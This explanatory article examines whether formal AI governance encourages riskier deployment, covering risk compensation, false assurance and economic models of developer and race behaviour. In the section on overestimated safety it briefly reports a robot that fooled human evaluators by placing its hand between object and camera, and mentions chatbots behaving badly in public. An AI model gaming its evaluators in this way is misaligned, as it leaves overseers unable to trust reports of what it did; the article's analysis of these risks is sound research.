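# Does Formal AI Governance Encourage Riskier Deployment? Risk Compensation and False Assurance

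## What risk compensation is and what formal AI governance consists of

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk because they are, or feel, better protected. Economists also call it offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Formal AI governance is the set of written and assigned controls that organisations and governments place on AI: policies, review boards, safety frameworks, audits, certificates and legal duties. Researchers have studied risk compensation on roads, in medicine and in workplaces for decades. Whether AI governance has the same effect on deployment decisions is a newer question, with far less direct evidence.

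Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to handle complaints. The managers let the agent draft replies but do not trust it to issue refunds or edit customer records. The company then sets up an AI review board, which tests the agent, requires a log of every action and makes a named person responsible for mistakes. Six months later, the managers let the agent issue refunds and edit records. The board has probably made each action less likely to go wrong, but the company may be no safer overall, because the agent now takes many more actions and a deleted record does more damage than a clumsy draft that an employee would have caught.

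The managers in this story need not have been careless, since they may have had good reasons both for refusing and for agreeing later. In the 2000 Haddon Memorial Lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described risk compensation as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions, which they can do deliberately. Writers on AI have begun to borrow the idea. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier technological disasters, warns that safety features can lead operators to behave more riskily. It supports this with the example of seat belts and a citation to the sociologist Bruno Latour, so the warning is an analogy that still needs testing on AI.

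### Four things that resemble risk compensation

Moral hazard is the incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear the harm. The retailer's managers would face it if an insurer paid for every wrong refund. In *Misapplying moral hazard*, Adolph gives flood insurance as a sound example: without a guarantee against loss, few households would build valuable property on land that floods routinely. Adolph rejects the popular claim that seat belts create moral hazard, because belted drivers still risk their own bodies and no payment makes up for death or severe disability. Risk compensation doesn't require shifting harm to others. A driver who speeds up because the brakes are better may bear all of the added risk. A company is closer to the flood-insurance case than a driver is, because most of what it can lose is money and some of the damage from its AI falls on other people. Both effects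 can therefore influence the same deployment decision.

In moral licensing, people who have behaved well then behave worse, as if the good conduct had earned them permission. The managers would be doing this if they opened the database because founding a review board had shown them to be responsible people, whatever they thought of the risk. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. It found a fairly large effect when other people could see what the participants did (a standardised difference of 0.65) and a small one when nobody could (0.13). Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and roughly zero, which suggests that licensing has more to do with reputation than with self-image. A company that announces a review board does have an audience, but the experiments tested individuals.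 The analysis also left out studies in which people took licence from somebody else's good deed, as a sales team relying on the review board's work would.

Crowding out occurs when one party's safety work replaces another's. If the retailer's engineers stop running their own tests because the board now runs some, the board's tests add less protection than they otherwise would, even if the agent's access never changes.

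False assurance is confidence that a governance measure creates without a matching fall in actual risk. It can come from symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible form of a control but doesn't change the underlying practice. Painted pedestrian crosswalks are a well-known example of false assurance. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer than the behaviour of approaching drivers justified. This is plausible, but crash counts don't measure how safe pedestrians felt.

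Risk compensation and false assurance can each occur alone. People may correctly judge that a safeguard makes them safer and still offset part of the improvement by working faster or producing more. A worthless certificate can give false assurance but does little damage while nobody acts on it. The combination is worrying because a company may expand its use of AI in the belief that it has protection it actually lacks.

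### The stronger claim of risk homeostasis

The concept of risk compensation does not specify how much of a safety gain people use up by taking less care. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) went much further, concluding that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept. According to the theory, people compare the risk they perceive with the level they accept, and become more or less careful until the two match.

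The entry on Wilde's theory in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) illustrates it with an imaginary cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so each smoker's risk is unchanged. Fewer of them quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise. Because people hold to an overall target level of risk, they then cut back on other unhealthy habits until the total death rate from lifestyle returns to its old level. On this view, a review board has no lasting effect unless it changes managers' appetite for risk. The theory has one lasting exception, which matters for false assurance. If people consistently underestimate a risk, actual risk can stay above the target indefinitely, much as a faulty thermometer keeps a house too hot.

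The road evidence does not fit such a simple rule. Evans compared the results of traffic measures with engineering predictions and found outcomes ranging from gains possibly larger than predicted to measures that made things worse. Wilde would reply that such departures are temporary, since people need time to notice that the accident rate has changed. This makes homeostasis difficult to refute with any short study. A study that finds some compensation also lends it little support, because most competing theories predict some compensation too.

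### The kinds of formal AI governance

The most local kind is company policy. Banks offer a current example, because their regulator has written down what it looks for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States, and the framework for examiners that the OCC (2026) issued covers permitted uses, risk classification, human control, checks on vendors, testing, monitoring and internal audit, along with an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers. (The document speaks of "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones had "AI". As Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains, a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term and left existing legal definitions alone for the time being.)

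Management standards are more general. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system. It is for organisations that provide or use AI products, according to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026). Organisations can be certified against it. Voluntary frameworks offer guidance that nobody has to follow. The main American example is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST, the US standards institute, released in January 2023 and is now revising. In September 2026, President Trump brought Silicon Valley executives together to sign a newer framework for regulating themselves, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models also publish frontier safety frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's, which link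 dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developers require before further training or release. Formal governance also includes statutes such as the EU AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of systems in high-risk uses to manage risks, produce technical documentation and provide for human oversight, among other duties.

These instruments affect deployment decisions in different ways. A policy that forbids an agent to access customer records limits use directly, and people who obey it cannot compensate by granting that access. A test or a monitoring system makes a given use safer, which makes more use attractive. A certificate also affects people outside the company. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the British standards body's description of the standard, lists reassuring stakeholders among its aims. The buyer of a certificate is therefore paying partly for confidence, which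 is legitimate as long as the risk has fallen to match.

### Exposure, incident rate and severity

A simple accounting identity keeps the possible effects apart:

harm = exposure × incident rate × severity

Exposure is how much a system is used and how much reach or autonomy it has. The incident rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and severity is the average damage per event. *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk* (Elvik, 2014) proposes measuring exposure in traffic by counting the events that could turn into an accident, and defines risk as the proportion of them that do. For the retailer's agent, the nearest equivalent would be an action that could go wrong, such as a refund or an edit to a record. Counting hours of operation or users would miss the change the managers made.

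The crosswalk study shows why the separation matters. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crossings, killing 18, and 31 on the unpainted ones, killing 3. The painted crossings therefore had six times as many deaths. Their rate per pedestrian was about twice as high, which implies that nearly three times as many people used them. Severity hardly differed, since about one in ten of those hit died in either group. Most of the sixfold difference in deaths came from heavier use, so the death counts alone would overstate the effect of the paint.

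A safeguard that works can also change how severe a failure is. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a climber whose chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls and the fall is worse. The paper applies the same pattern to an AI system that keeps growing more powerful. If a safety measure is certain to postpone the first failure until the system is stronger, and failures of stronger systems are worse, then the measure does harm. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are demanding. They leave out the chance that the measure prevents the failure altogether, or that people use the delay to prepare. The premise about severity is quite realistic for the retailer, since an agent with database access can do more damage with one mistake than an agent that drafts letters.

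### Calculating the offset

The total effect of a governance measure is its direct effect plus its behavioural effect. The direct effect is the change in harm that would follow if everyone went on behaving as before. The behavioural effect is whatever people's responses add or take away. The offset expresses the behavioural effect as a share of the expected gain:

offset = (observed incidents − expected incidents) ÷ (original incidents − expected incidents)

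Suppose the retailer had 100 incidents a year, and its engineers expected a new safeguard to reduce that to 60, but the company then observes 70. Changed behaviour cancelled 10 of the 40 incidents the safeguard was expected to prevent, so the offset is 25%. Evans expressed the same relation as the actual safety change equalling (1 + f) times the expected change, where f is the feedback from users' behaviour. Here the actual reduction is 30% and the expected one 40%, so f is −0.25, the offset with its sign reversed.

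| Incidents after the safeguard | Offset | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −25% | 0.25 | Larger gain than expected |
| 60 | 0% | 0 | Gain as expected |
| 70 | 25% | −0.25 | A quarter of the gain lost |
| 100 | 100% | −1 | No gain |
| 120 | 150% | −1.5 | The measure backfires |

The top row of the table describes a real possibility. Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt may make drivers more careful by reminding them that they could crash. A risk assessment might likewise make managers more careful if they had never thought about what their AI agent could delete.

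An offset of 25% can have quite different causes, and a count of incidents is not enough to tell them apart. In one case, the agent performs a million actions a year both before and after, but employees check its work less closely, so the rate falls only to 70 incidents per million. In another, the rate falls to 60 per million, as the engineers predicted, but the company increases the number of actions by a sixth, so there are again 70 incidents.

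The calculation also depends on the figure of 60 being correct. If the safeguard was weaker than the engineers believed and could have prevented only 30 incidents, then an observed total of 70 involves no behavioural response. Evans objected to the term "risk compensation" for a related reason. It names a mechanism, when often people have observed only a gap between prediction and result.

### Private benefit and harm to outsiders

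More deployment does not by itself show that governance has failed. People accept risk to get something in return, and the ILO Encyclopaedia entry describes drivers and workers who turn a potential safety gain into more mobility, speed or output. For the retailer, the gain might be that customers get their refunds in a minute instead of a week.

Suppose the retailer doubles its use of the agent after adding the safeguard, so that there are 120 incidents a year instead of the 60 there would have been at the old level of use. Suppose also that the added use earns the company $1 million, and that each incident costs the company $10,000 and its customers $20,000. The 60 extra incidents cost the company $600,000, leaving it $400,000 ahead, but they cost customers $1.2 million. Together, the company and its customers are $800,000 worse off, unless quicker service is worth at least that much to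 the customers. If each incident cost customers only $5,000, the company and its customers would together be $100,000 better off, even though incidents had risen from 100 before the safeguard to 120.

The same division exists on the road. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* points out that a driver who responds to a belt and an airbag by going faster trades personal safety for time and puts pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles at more risk. The belt and airbag protect only the people inside the car. A review board could have the same effect if its procedures did more to protect the company from lawsuits than to protect customers from errors. The managers might then judge their own risk quite accurately and expand the agent's access on that basis, while the risk to customers increased.

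## How one developer responds when its systems become safer

Whether a safeguard lowers total risk depends on how much more people use a system once it is safer. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell models this choice for a single AI developer whose system could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The model also applies to less severe harms, as long as heavier use brings both more benefit and a higher chance of one fixed bad outcome. Trammell aims to identify when risk compensation should be large or small, and takes no position on how large it is in AI.

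### The developer's choice

People outside the developer first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which measures how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The probability that no catastrophe follows is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Survival is certain when C is zero. P falls as C rises, but it falls more slowly when S is larger. A commenter objected that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe at all, so P should not start falling straight away. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still entirely safe.

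The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, so its expected payoff is

P(C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The constant k is the value the developer places on life without the system, compared with catastrophe. A developer with a positive k would rather have no system than a catastrophe, as nearly everyone would. If k is zero, the developer considers the two equally bad, and if k is negative, the developer prefers the catastrophe. C is measured in units of benefit, so each additional unit adds one unit to the payoff on survival.

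A slightly higher C raises the payoff on survival by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by the proportion 1/S. The developer keeps raising C until the two proportions are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

C = S − k

or zero if S is no larger than k. Putting this back into the formula for P gives a survival probability of exp(−(1 − k/S)) for any developer that deploys at all.

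When k is zero, the probability of avoiding catastrophe, P, is always exp(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work people do, because the developer offsets the entire safety gain by taking more risk. This resembles Wilde's risk homeostasis, but the developer is weighing benefit against danger, not trying to return to a target level of risk. When k is positive, P is 1 until S reaches k and then declines towards 0.37, so safety work beyond that point makes catastrophe more likely. P rises with S only when k is negative, and even then it stays below 0.37.

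The order of moves matters because P would simply rise if the developer fixed C before outsiders added safety work. The model leaves out the developer's own safety effort, so crowding out does not affect these results.

### A case in which safety work backfires

A developer with k = 1 and safety work at S = 2 chooses C = 1, which gives P = 0.61 and a 39% chance of catastrophe. Safety work then doubles to S = 4. If the developer left C at 1, P would rise to 0.78 and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 22%. Instead, it raises C to 3, so P falls to 0.47 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 53%. The increase in C offsets about 178% of the risk reduction that the extra safety work would have produced with C unchanged.

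By its own standards, the developer is right to move to C = 3. Its expected payoff was 1.21 before the extra safety work. With that work, the payoff would have been 1.56 if the developer had kept C at 1, and it is 1.89 at C = 3.

C triples when S doubles because k is fixed at 1. Doubling S halves the proportional loss of survival from each extra unit of C, so the developer raises C until the proportional gain from each extra unit is halved too. This happens when C + k doubles from 2 to 4, which takes C from 1 to 3. P changes because it depends only on the ratio between C and S, and C has grown faster.

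*Notes on risk compensation* explains the result by comparing safety work to a price cut. The developer gives up some of its probability of survival to gain capability. When S doubles, it can have twice as much C at the same P, so it gives up less survival for each unit of capability. In the comparison, capability is like carrots and survival is like potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, a shopper will probably buy more of them, but could buy either more or fewer potatoes. Someone who always cooks the same stew will spend part of the saving on potatoes, while someone who only wants calories will switch to carrots. A developer with a positive k leans towards the second shopper, because it values survival even without any capability. It mostly chooses survival when capability requires a large sacrifice, and gives up some of that survival for more capability when the sacrifice becomes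 small.

Some safety work doesn't make the dangerous options more attractive. Trammell recommends work that improves the safety of a moderately capable system the developer was going to deploy anyway more than it improves the safety of the more capable system the developer was holding back. For the retailer, a check that catches errors in drafted letters would qualify, because it gives the managers no reason to let the agent edit customer records.

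### What a cap on deployment changes

These results assume that benefits can grow without limit, which Trammell considers unrealistic. A retailer has a limited number of complaints to handle, and a more capable system costs more to build and run. If going above C = 3 isn't worthwhile, the developer stops there however safe the system becomes. With k = 1, its choices are as follows.

| Safety work S | C, no cap | P, no cap | C, capped at 3 | P, capped at 3 |
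|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 23 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.88 |

Restraint is the gap between what the developer deploys and what it would deploy if safety were no concern. It is 2 units at S = 2 and zero at S = 4. Beyond S = 4, the developer has no restraint left to give up, so further safety work raises P, as most people would expect. The relation between safety work and survival is therefore U-shaped, and S has to triple from 2 to 6 before survival is as likely as it was at the start.

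A hard cap makes the change at S = 4 unrealistically sudden. Trammell expects people near their limit to still respond a little, so making planes 1% safer would lead to slightly more flying, but much less than 1% more.

A rule can also cap C below the level the developer would choose. If a regulator had held C at 1 while S rose from 2 to 4, P would have risen to 0.78, with none of the gain lost. However, the developer's expected payoff would be 1.56 instead of 1.89, and whoever sets the cap has to resist the argument that the system is now safe enough to raise it. The example still shows why a governance program that both improves a system and limits its use is less exposed to compensation than one that only improves it.

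*Notes on risk compensation* uses aviation to illustrate the U-shape. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight. Passengers would gain little from reckless flying, perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video, so there was little incentive for risk compensation. However, the early rise is in the number of crashes, while the later fall is in the rate per flight. The model cannot separate these two measures because P combines exposure and the incident rate in one number.

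Heroin is at the other end of the scale. It has far fewer users than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous, and it kills fewer people. Trammell thinks that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably end up with more users and cause more deaths than alcohol does now. The danger currently leads people to give up most of what they might get from the drug, and a safer version would remove that reason. Motor racing is a milder case, since driving slightly faster can win a race.

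### Whether AI developers are holding back

The model therefore predicts strong compensation only where fear of harm is holding people back, since those already moving as fast as they can cannot speed up. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thought AI developers were not showing "meaningful restraint" and perhaps never would, in which case safety work is "purely good in the straightforward way".

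Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time but expected that this could well change. Systems that were neither very capable nor very dangerous gave them little reason to hold back. If a developer could build a system with enormous potential benefits and large risks, it might stop well short of what it could do, and safety work would then have more effect on its decision. In the table, a developer with S = 12 and a cap of 3 has a survival probability of 0.78. If a technical breakthrough raised the cap to 20, the developer would move to C = 11 and its survival probability would drop to 0.40. It would then be 9 units below its cap, so the next safety improvement would again lead to more deployment.

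The exchange began with a 2024 post, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. Greater capability makes restraint more plausible in principle, but it also makes systems more profitable to release, so any estimate of restraint has to be based on evidence about what companies decline to deploy. In fields where researchers have measured risk compensation, safety improvements usually do some good, and Trammell accepts that compensation is probably only partial in most cases.

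One possible example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. Trammell suggests that because the method makes models more reliable, it may have made companies comfortable with releasing more capable ones. This is hard to establish, because a more reliable model is also a better product, and companies might have released the improved models just as eagerly if they had never worried about safety. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that the same techniques often make AI both safer and more useful.

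### When the developer is wrong about safety

So far the developer has known exactly how safe its system is. Now suppose S stays at 2 but the developer believes it has risen to 4, perhaps because an auditor has approved a safeguard that doesn't work. The developer chooses C = 3, just as it would if the improvement were real. It expects a survival probability of 0.47, but the actual probability is 0.22. The chance of catastrophe has doubled from 39% to 78%.

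This is a pure case of false assurance. The audit has no direct effect, because the system is as dangerous as before at every level of C, but it has a behavioural effect, because the developer chooses C based on the S it believes in. The offset is undefined here because its formula divides by the expected safety gain, which a correct forecast would have put at zero. The added risk brings no benefit, even to the developer, whose true expected payoff falls from 1.21 to 0.89, below the payoff of 1 it would get by deploying nothing. A developer that compensates for a real improvement is better off by its own standards, so even a purely self-interested developer has a reason to pay for honest audits.

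A constantly overconfident developer, one that always believes S is twice its true value, chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, real safety work that raises S from 2 to 4 lowers P from 0.22 to 0.17. The risk is much higher throughout than for a well-informed developer, but the response goes in the same direction. Trammell shows that compensation is stronger when people overestimate how much a measure has improved safety, and weaker when they underestimate it. If S rose to 4 and the developer still believed it was 2, C would stay at 1 and P would reach 0.78. Secret safety work would therefore be ideal in theory, but a developer usually has to know about a safety technique to use it.

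Developers can overestimate safety in several ways. Guest and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which convinced the human evaluators that it had succeeded. They also worry that techniques that work well on current systems will fail on more capable ones. Early in 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that behaved badly in public. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft had not suppressed this behaviour with existing methods, since the episode made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. That argument applies only to failures that are visible and do little harm.

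Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) makes a more general argument about the same gap between real and apparent safety. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while safety problems they can see remain unsolved, but other problems are too obscure for them to notice. Solving the visible ones brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the rest, so Dai concludes that this work may have little value or even do harm, and that making hidden problems visible is worth almost as much as solving them. A commenter questioned whether leaders would really stop because of a visible problem, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal over its chatbot Grok. If visible problems don't delay deployment, solving them can't speed it up. One contract is weak evidence about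 leaders in general, but the argument again depends on their restraint, which needs to be tested.

Governance can also correct a false belief. If a competent evaluation showed the overconfident developer that S was 2 and not 4, the developer would reduce C from 3 to 1, and P would recover from 0.22 to 0.61, even though the system itself would be no safer. A test or audit that changes only perceived risk can therefore do great good or great damage, depending on whether it brings the developer's belief closer to the truth.

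### When deployment pays for the developer but not for society

A developer with accurate beliefs can still deploy too much if other people have more to lose than it does. Guest and colleagues call this problem the dangerous valley. When a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer withholds it, and when it is very safe, deployment is good for everyone. In between, the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but still too dangerous for society. A safety improvement that moves the system into this range but not past it does harm.

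The model reproduces the valley if society gets the same benefit from C as the developer but values life without the system at 3, compared with the developer's k of 1. With no deployment, society's payoff is 3. At S = 2 the developer deploys C = 1, and society's expected payoff falls to 2.43. At S = 4 the developer deploys C = 3, and society's expected payoff is 2.83, still below 3. If C cannot go above 3, society does better than with no deployment only once S passes about 4.3, and at S = 12 its payoff is 4.67. Safety work that stops at S = 4 therefore leaves society worse off than no safety work would, although the same work is useful if it continues to S = 12.

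Guest and colleagues propose licences, which would let a regulator block deployments riskier than society accepts, and controls on large computing clusters, which would reduce the number of companies able to make the decision alone. Liability might also help. If the developer had to bear everyone's losses, its k would rise from 1 to 3, and at S = 4 it would choose C = 1, with a survival probability of 0.78.

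These remedies address a difference in interests, but people disagree about how much of the problem comes from that difference. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thought that people at AI companies and safety researchers outside them want much the same things and mainly disagree about the facts. Trammell expected their preferences to differ as well but accepted that the factual disagreement could matter more. If so, better evidence about risk would help more than liability, because a developer that believes its system is safe doesn't expect to pay damages.

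### Time lags and other assumptions

In the model, the developer responds to extra safety work immediately, but the retailer's managers took six months. The safety benefit is real during such a lag. With k = 1, survival probability is 0.78 until the developer adjusts and 0.47 afterwards, so an evaluator who measured the risk before the adjustment would report a success. Trammell therefore recommends safety work in areas where people will take a long time to respond, and warns researchers against concluding that a new paper had no effect on deployment just because nothing changed within a month.

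Most AI failures are much smaller than an existential catastrophe and can happen many times, but safety improvements can still lead to more harm from them. Suppose a retailer could let an AI agent handle a million actions a year, each earning 10 cents, and each incident, such as a bad refund, costs $10,000. At one incident per 50,000 actions, the agent would earn $100,000 and cause $200,000 of damage, so the managers leave it switched off. A safeguard that cuts the rate to one in 200,000 makes the agent profitable, and the retailer goes from no incidents to five a year. A further improvement to one in a million reduces this to one incident a year, because the agent already handles every available action. The important difference from an existential catastrophe is that the managers can restrict the agent after a few incidents, while a developer would get no second attempt.

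The choice of an exponential formula affects the size of the result more than its direction. Trammell also considered P = 1 − C²/S, which makes the first increases in capability almost harmless. With k = 0, the developer again offsets the whole safety gain, though the probability of survival now stays at two thirds. With k = 1, when S rises from 5 to 16, the developer raises C from 1 to 2 and P falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If C had stayed at 1, P would have risen to 0.94. The safety work still lowers P, but much less than under the original formula, where tripling S from 2 to 6 reduced P from 0.61 to 0.43.

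Danger might instead begin at a threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats a developer as safe if and only if its capability stays below the highest level that current safety research can handle. Such a developer could respond to every safety advance by raising capability up to the new threshold without adding risk. Compensation would be dangerous only if the developer misjudged where the threshold was. Frontier safety frameworks make a similar assumption, so they depend heavily on the quality of the tests that locate the threshold.

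The model also leaves out time, since the developer chooses C only once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to its dangers. Whether delay reduces risk depends on which effect is larger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety. With good policy, risk can then rise at first and later fall as technology improves, so a cap on benefits is not the only way to reduce it.

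Finally, the developer in the model has no competitors, and the risk depends only on its decision. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* why restraint is harder for a real company. A company ahead of its rivals can slow down and spend more time on safety, but only while its lead lasts. If it drops out altogether, the companies that carry on still pose the risk it wanted to avoid.

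## How competition and shared responsibility change the response

A developer that uses a safety advance entirely to reduce danger may lose to a rival that uses the same advance to release a stronger system. Companies also share responsibility for safety when one builds a model and another adapts it for customers, and each can leave safety work to the other. Competition and shared responsibility can each offset part of a safety gain, even when everyone involved judges the risks correctly.

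### Rivals who share a safety advance

In a 2022 working paper, Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff model, in which companies compete to deploy a risky new technology. Each company can choose a stronger system, which improves its chance of winning, or a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, uses it to explain how AI systems could be just as dangerous after a safety breakthrough as before.

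For example, suppose a system with performance 10 has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, a system with performance 15 has a 5% chance, and every company deploys the weaker one. Researchers then publish a breakthrough that reduces the stronger system's risk to 2%. A company that stays at performance 10 would now be safer than before, but it would have to compete with rivals whose performance-15 systems are no riskier than their old ones. If every company switches to the stronger system, customers get better systems, but the risk is still 2% because competition has cancelled the safety gain.

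The outcome changes once companies reach the highest performance they can attain. If nobody can exceed a performance of 15 at a bearable cost, and careless companies are already deploying systems at that level with a 5% risk, the breakthrough simply lowers that risk to 2%. Safety research therefore helps most reliably where companies are least cautious, as it did for Trammell's single developer once benefits were capped. The model doesn't account for safety techniques that also raise the performance limit. Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation in that case, though probably less than among companies far below the limit.

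Full backfiring also requires that the advance work at all levels of performance and that a particular formula determine who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation calls these two assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers the result highly unlikely in practice. In the model, safety research can reduce risk if it doesn't carry over to stronger systems, or if it makes only the leading company safer.

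The effect of subsidising a single company can also reverse as the subsidy grows. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. When higher performance makes safety expensive enough, a small subsidy to one company can make a disaster more likely because it intensifies the race. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. This remedy is demanding because the government must choose which company will win.

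### Why hostility moves the turning point

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies similar reasoning to two rival states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and between −1 and 0 if it loses. The payoff from losing represents how hostile the states are, since losing to an enemy is worse than losing to a friendly power.

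In their example with a hostility of 0.3, the states' behaviour depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it. Above about 20%, both states wait while one is behind, and they deploy the weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version immediately, and both states deploy the most powerful one if they draw level. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that moves the risk from just above either threshold to just below it makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. Once the states always deploy their most powerful versions, further improvements reduce the total risk.

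This turning point comes sooner when the states are more hostile, and a simplified case with a single decision shows why. The powerful version reduces a state's chance of losing by 30 percentage points compared with the weaker one. At a hostility of 0.3, a state accepts up to 9 extra percentage points of disaster risk for that advantage (30 × 0.3), and at 0.6 it accepts up to 18. If the powerful version adds 15 points of risk, only the more hostile state deploys it. If researchers then cut the added risk to 8 points, the less hostile state switches to the powerful version and its disaster risk rises by 8 points, while the more hostile state's risk falls by 7.

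Hostility is still bad for safety, and Stafford and colleagues find that greater hostility never lowers the overall risk of disaster. Before the research, the hostile state took 15 points of extra risk and the other state took none. Afterwards, both took 8. Safety research reduces risk more between enemies only because they have already given up their restraint.

Risk compensation reverses a safety gain more easily here than in the safety-performance tradeoff model, probably because the states choose among a few distinct versions. A small safety improvement can lead a state to switch to the next version, while a company that can adjust performance gradually has no reason to make a large change. Real deployment decisions can be gradual, such as how many complaints a retailer's AI agent handles each week, or all-or-nothing, such as whether the agent can edit customer records.

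Stafford and colleagues marked their 2022 draft as preliminary, and its percentages come from inputs they chose. The general pattern also appears in versions of the model with more than two racers and in versions where a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings about powerful weapons until the findings can substantially reduce the risk, or work on making a less powerful alternative safer. If a rival is already deploying the dangerous version, though, waiting delays any reduction in its risk.

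### How much of the gain a race cancels

In a newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the loss is around a third. Three AI companies divide their computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Arriving first improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. The example starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

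If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their pace, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. This offsets about 26% of the potential reduction in risk. The offset rises to about 34% if safety research becomes 50% more productive, but it is only about 29% if productivity doubles, because the companies reach their maximum pace.

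Requiring every company to spend more on safety also helps less than it would if the pace of research were fixed. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the companies put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on the pace of research, the risk would be about 4%. The companies can leave no computing power for customers only because the model doesn't count revenue from customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

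These figures are relevant to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so in the model it can reduce risk by improving safety work but doesn't change the reward for speed. If only one of the model's three companies nearly stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and risk falls by 27% of the amount it would if all three slowed down together.

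In the same model, risk also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two companies to 75% with three. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when an industry's resources are split among more companies, less goes to safety and more to speed. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

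Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The companies run no risk as long as their systems stay within what that knowledge can handle. Going further exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits. The only stable outcome is a race when the danger beyond that point is low, and for both to keep pace with safety knowledge when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can happen.

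Making reckless development less dangerous can therefore start a race. If both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and 5% if they kept pace with safety, they would prefer to race whenever the added danger was below 5% a year, even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. A safeguard that lowered that danger from 8% to 4% would remove their common interest in restraint. Faster progress in safety knowledge has the opposite effect, because companies can then grow faster without taking on the added danger. The two kinds of safety work may look alike to the engineers doing them, but only safeguards that make racing less dangerous make it more attractive to develop AI faster than anyone knows how to control it.

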